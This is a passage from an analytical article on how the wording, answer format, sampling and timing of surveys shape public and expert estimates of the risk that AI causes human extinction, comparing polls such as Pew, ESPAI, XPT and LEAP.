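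- "Risk": also in September, the pollster Public First asked 2,064 adults online for Politico how great a risk there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% considered it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, or 63% in all. A Chinese-language report by Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet, adds that 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none, which would bring the total who saw any risk to 78%.
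- "Likely": in May and June, 27% of 3,008 registered voters said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, as Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues.

Differences other than the verb could explain part of the gap between 78% and 27%. The polls covered different populations, and both September polls followed a burst of news about industry insiders' warnings. The wordings also set different thresholds. Almost anything "could potentially" happen, but an event with a 10% chance isn't "likely", so someone who believes the chance is 10% could be counted in both of the high figures and left out of the low one.

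The Politico answers to a single question support a headline of 17%, 37%, 63% or 78%, depending on whether the writer counts only "almost certain" or includes every level of risk. Quinnipiac's 73% falls between the last two, which makes sense if most people who see a small risk aren't concerned about it.

A survey question that makes people choose between two dangers can make either one look like a minor concern. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. That same month, Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about autonomous AI agents or about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% chose autonomous agents while 52% chose humans.

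The date of a survey can affect the answers even when the wording stays the same. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Anyone comparing a 2023 poll with a differently worded 2026 poll could easily mistake this shift for a wording effect.

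### Five surveys with better samples

Most of the polls above drew on opt-in panels. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that used probability samples, conducted by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. These surveys asked about AI in general rather than extinction, and in each one, more Americans held a negative view than a positive one.

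Fewer people chose the positive answer when the question offered a middle option. In Pew's 2026 survey, 52% said they were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited and 37% were equally concerned and excited. Gallup also offered a middle answer, and again only 9% chose the positive one. Quinnipiac's March poll asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% said harm and 34% said good. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by almost six to one in Pew's survey but by less than two to one in Quinnipiac's. The questions differ in other ways too, so the middle option may not explain the whole gap.

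Pew's series also shows that a change of wording doesn't have to disturb a trend. In 2021, Pew defined AI for people and called it "artificial intelligence computer programs". It dropped both the definition and the phrase in 2022, and the share who were more concerned than excited went from 37% to 38%. That share then rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, when the wording stayed the same (Pew Research Center, 2025).

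Roser's result is good evidence that American opinion of AI is negative in 2026, but some wordings might still produce the opposite result. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 41% expected AI to do more harm than good and only 9% expected more good. Three months later, Elsey and Moss of Rethink Priorities found the reverse, with 31% expecting more harm and 48% more good. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have brought more frightening machines to mind. Elsey and Moss offered more grades of good and harm, which may have changed how many people chose the middle. They couldn't tell whether the description, the answer options or the sample caused the reversal. It is safest to report which side leads when the margin is wide across several question formats, as it is now for AI in general.

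## Whether public and expert answers can be compared

The median researcher in ESPAI gave a probability of 5%. In January 2024, the technology news site Decrypt misreported that figure as a share of experts and compared it with a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a threat. The comparison made Americans seem about twelve times as likely as experts to be worried.

41% to 51% of the researchers answered 10% or more, depending on the version of the question. Like the 61%, these figures are shares of respondents, but the comparison is still loose because people can call AI a threat without having a probability in mind.

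Comparing probabilities works better. In 2023, the median estimate was 15% among US adults surveyed by Rethink Priorities and 5% among researchers in ESPAI. The means were closer, at 26% for the public and 14.4% for ESPAI's 100-year version. The public was estimating extinction alone by 2100, while the researchers were estimating a broader event with a later deadline or none, so the differences in wording should have raised the researchers' answers relative to the public's. These two surveys therefore suggest that the public saw two or three times as much risk as the researchers, rather than twelve times as much.

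Analysts can also make the reverse mistake of treating a predicted share of respondents as a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys 339 experts in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It asked them what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", rather than "moderate" or "slow". The average answer was 23%, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert could be sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and also be sure that those people will be wrong. The institute corrected the text after critics pointed this out.

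### What has to match

Before attributing a gap to the difference between the public and experts, a reader should check that the two surveys match in six ways.

- Outcome: in the XPT, experts gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, but a 20% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years.
- Time horizon: in LEAP's 2026 survey on major risks, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe on that scale at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100, assuming slow AI progress.
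- Conditions: the 2% rose to 10% when the same experts assumed rapid progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).
- Answer format: a typed percentage, a range chosen from a list and "1 in X" can all produce different numbers from the same person.
- Date: the XPT ended in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and most of the polls in this area came later.
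- Sampling: about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the CAIS statement in a 2024 survey, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll that used the same sentence.

Using the same wording for the public and experts is not enough to make their answers comparable. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares put ESPAI's main question to people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Before the talk, the median answer among 89 attendees was about 50%, ten times ESPAI's figure.

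The attendees were asked about the same outcome as the ESPAI respondents, but almost everything else differed. They had to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which rules out futures where governments step in to prevent a catastrophe. They also chose from seven ranges instead of typing a number. Five of the seven were above 20%, and the middle one was 40–60%, so anyone who took the middle of the list as a normal answer would have answered about 50%. People who go to a talk with that title are also not typical of the public. Kestin and Soares acknowledge all these differences and the gap of more than two years between the surveys, but nobody can tell from their data how much each one contributed.

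The ranges also make the effect of the talk look larger. The median rose from 50% to 70% afterwards, but the mean rose by only 6 points, and 61% of attendees chose the same range both times.

### The same questions for both groups

The XPT comes much closer to a fair comparison. According to Williams, who wrote about the results with the institute, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments) took part between June and October 2022. The institute also put some of the same questions to 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US, recruited through Prolific. All three groups answered in percentages.

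| Median probability by 2100 | Public | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 2% | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1% | 6% (all experts) |

Here the experts gave a higher probability than the public, which reverses the result from Rethink Priorities and ESPAI. The ranking also depends on who counts as an expert, because the superforecasters gave a much lower probability than the public.

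The groups answered under different conditions, though. The experts and superforecasters had four months to discuss the questions in teams, with prizes for useful arguments, while the public filled in a survey. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts and superforecasters didn't change each other's views much. But Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in an interview (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that the AI experts had started at 6% on extinction from AI and finished at 3%. Since the public had no discussion, the experts' initial 6% may be fairer to compare with the public's 2%. That would make the experts' estimate three times the public's, rather than one and a half times.

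The samples are another weakness. About 500 people applied to take part as experts, and the institute's assistants judged who qualified. Karger says the result was in many ways a convenience sample, and thinks some of the most worried experts may have been too busy to join. But people from the effective altruism community, many of whom take these risks seriously, were overrepresented among the experts. Three superforecasters told Karger they weren't interested because they didn't consider the risks serious.

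The two public medians also differ far more than the two expert medians, which were 3% and 5%. Both public surveys recruited on Prolific and asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, yet the median was 2% in one and 15% in the other. The XPT's public respondents were graduates who answered before ChatGPT came out. Rethink Priorities polled US adults in general in 2023, in a survey that also asked about the CAIS statement. Any of these differences could have affected the answers. The reversal in the ranking therefore comes mainly from the difference between the public medians.

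### Percentages and odds

The institute then surveyed the same public sample again with a different answer format. It showed people ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

The median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 1 in 30 million, and for extinction from any cause it was 1 in 15 million. Compared with the earlier answers of 2% and 5%, these are lower by factors of

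$$0.02 \times 30{,}000{,}000 = 600{,}000 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.05 \times 15{,}000{,}000 = 750{,}000$$

The wording had a large effect on the probabilities people gave, but the ratio between the two risks changed much less. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. A ratio of medians is a crude measure, but it suggests that people's views about which risks are larger may be steadier than the probabilities they give.

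The same people answered both versions of the question instead of being split between them, and no control group repeated the percentage question. Chance can't plausibly explain such a large drop, but the answer format and the reference events changed together, so either or both could have caused it.

The usual explanation is anchoring. Someone asked for a percentage tends to think of whole numbers between 0 and 100, while someone who has just read about lightning deaths and future presidents has much smaller numbers in mind. In follow-up work, the institute removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability still listed. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these people may be badly calibrated, or may be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, their number is a way of saying "very low", and multiplying it by eight billion lives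 would make no sense.

Karger gives a similar example from the other end of the scale. When a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause human extinction, she said she was an optimist and suggested about 15%.

Reference events can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that a random American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, closer to the true figure, which Karger put at around 1 in 50,000. This is one person's guess about one risk, and lightning deaths are much more informative about bee stings than about AI. Still, the example shows why a lower answer isn't necessarily more biased.

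### Does the drop undermine the expert figures?

If researchers' percentages are as sensitive to wording as the public's, ESPAI's 5% could represent a tiny probability. Katja Grace argues against this in AI Impacts' FAQ, saying that a researcher who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would probably enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also answered 10% or 50%, and it's hard to believe that all of them were confused attempts to express a tiny number. She adds that, to her knowledge, the effect has been seen only once, and that even if it is common, the lower answers might not be more reliable.

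The public's results don't necessarily contradict Grace's first point, even though the median for extinction from any cause was 5% before it fell to almost nothing. A few changed answers can move a median a long way. People who had answered 0% or 1% could have switched to tiny fractions, and the median would have fallen that far if just enough people from the upper half joined them, even if nearly everyone else in that half kept their answers. Researchers would need to follow individual answers from one survey to the next to test her argument.

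She also argues that if seeing examples of rare events makes people lower their estimates, researchers who have thought at length about the social impacts of advanced AI should give lower probabilities, since they have probably come across such examples. In ESPAI, these researchers gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities. This is reasonable evidence, though people who find the risk plausible may be more likely to spend time thinking about it.

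A member of the institute's staff, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the format to affect experts less because most already had views on the subject, and superforecasters less because they are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but a smaller effect on experts could still change the comparison a lot. If odds and reference events reduced the AI experts' 3% by a factor of only 1,000, their answer would be about 1 in 33,000. Their estimate would then be 900 times the public's, instead of one and a half times. The format leaves the comparison between the groups intact only if it changes both groups' answers by about the same factor.

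### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning people to answer in percentages or odds, each with or without reference events. Both formats would need the same reference events, so lightning would appear as 1 in 300,000 in the odds version and about 0.0003% in the percentage version.

Suppose the medians came out at 2% for plain percentages, 1 in 1,000 for odds alone, 1 in 100,000 for reference events alone, and 1 in 30 million for both. Odds alone would then lower the answer by a factor of 20, and reference events alone by a factor of 2,000. If the two worked independently, both together would lower it by a factor of 40,000, to 1 in 2 million. The remaining factor of 15 would come from the combination. (These medians are invented, apart from the first and last.)

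A fifth group could see only common events, such as dice rolls, to test whether people's answers follow whatever numbers they are shown. Reporting the share of people whose estimates fall below a fixed level, such as 1 in 1,000, would also be sensible because medians can jump. Half of the participants would have to be experts, or the experiment could not measure the gap between experts and the public.

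As of early December 2026, the institute doesn't appear to have published such an experiment or repeated the odds question with experts. Karger mentioned a large study of how to ask about low probabilities, with early signs that some methods produce more accurate answers. The study uses events with known frequencies, so researchers can check the answers. Murphy and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that they had tested default values and the order of options in LEAP and would report the results later. They also planned to test question wording.

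### A format test with both groups

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) shows how researchers can test question formats on experts and the public together, though it asked whether AI systems will have subjective experience, not whether they are dangerous. The survey, conducted in May 2024, included 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults. Each person was assigned, presumably at random, to questions with either fixed dates or fixed probabilities, as in ESPAI's timeline questions.

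| Question | AI researchers (median) | Public (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that such systems exist in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Probability by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Probability by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year when the probability reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year when the probability reaches 90% | 2100 | 2075 |

After fitting a curve to each person's answers, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference in the 50% date between the formats or between the groups. But the same change of format affected every forecast in the 2016 round of ESPAI, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and in 2023 it moved the forecast for HLMI by 17 years. The size of the format's effect may therefore depend on the AI question being asked.

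The results at the far end of the table are less reassuring, because the two question formats rank the groups differently. Researchers gave a higher probability than the public for 2100, but the public gave an earlier year when asked for the date at which the probability would reach 90%. This may be because people who had to name a year couldn't answer "never". The public gave "never" a median probability of 25%, compared with 10% among researchers, so leaving out that option probably distorted the public's answers more. Testing the formats only on researchers could have missed this.

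### Expecting harm and disliking AI

Two newer projects put the same questions to experts and the public, and their results seem at first to disagree. In LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%, and the public 35%. The public group is unusual because earlier in the project it consisted largely of keen participants from the institute's previous studies.

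Pew Research Center's 2025 report on the public and AI experts, however, found the public more pessimistic about AI than the experts. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults from its probability-based panel and 1,013 US experts, mostly during the same months of 2024. It recruited the experts from authors and presenters at AI conferences, and the expert results represent only the people who responded. Among the public, 51% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of the experts. Only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of the experts.

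Both results can be true. Experts may expect AI to do more of everything, including harm, and still think the benefits will outweigh the harm. In LEAP's first surveys, the median expert predicted that AI would assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, while the public predicted 10%. Someone who expects AI to run much of the economy should also expect more accidents. The questions that both groups answered in each project don't show which group is more worried about extinction, because they were about an event that kills 50 people and about general concern.

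Whether public and expert estimates of extinction risk can be compared depends on which two numbers are used. Comparing the public's 1 in 30 million with the experts' 3% would be especially misleading, because it would make experts look 900,000 times as pessimistic.

| Public's median for extinction from AI | Experts' median | Higher figure | Main problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (Rethink Priorities, 2023) | 5% (ESPAI, 2023, including disempowerment) | Public | Different outcomes, deadlines and surveys |
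| 2% (XPT public survey, 2022) | 3% (XPT, 2022) | Experts | Only the experts had months of discussion, and neither sample was random |
| 1 in 30 million (XPT follow-up) | Nobody has collected one | Unknown | Experts have not answered in this format |
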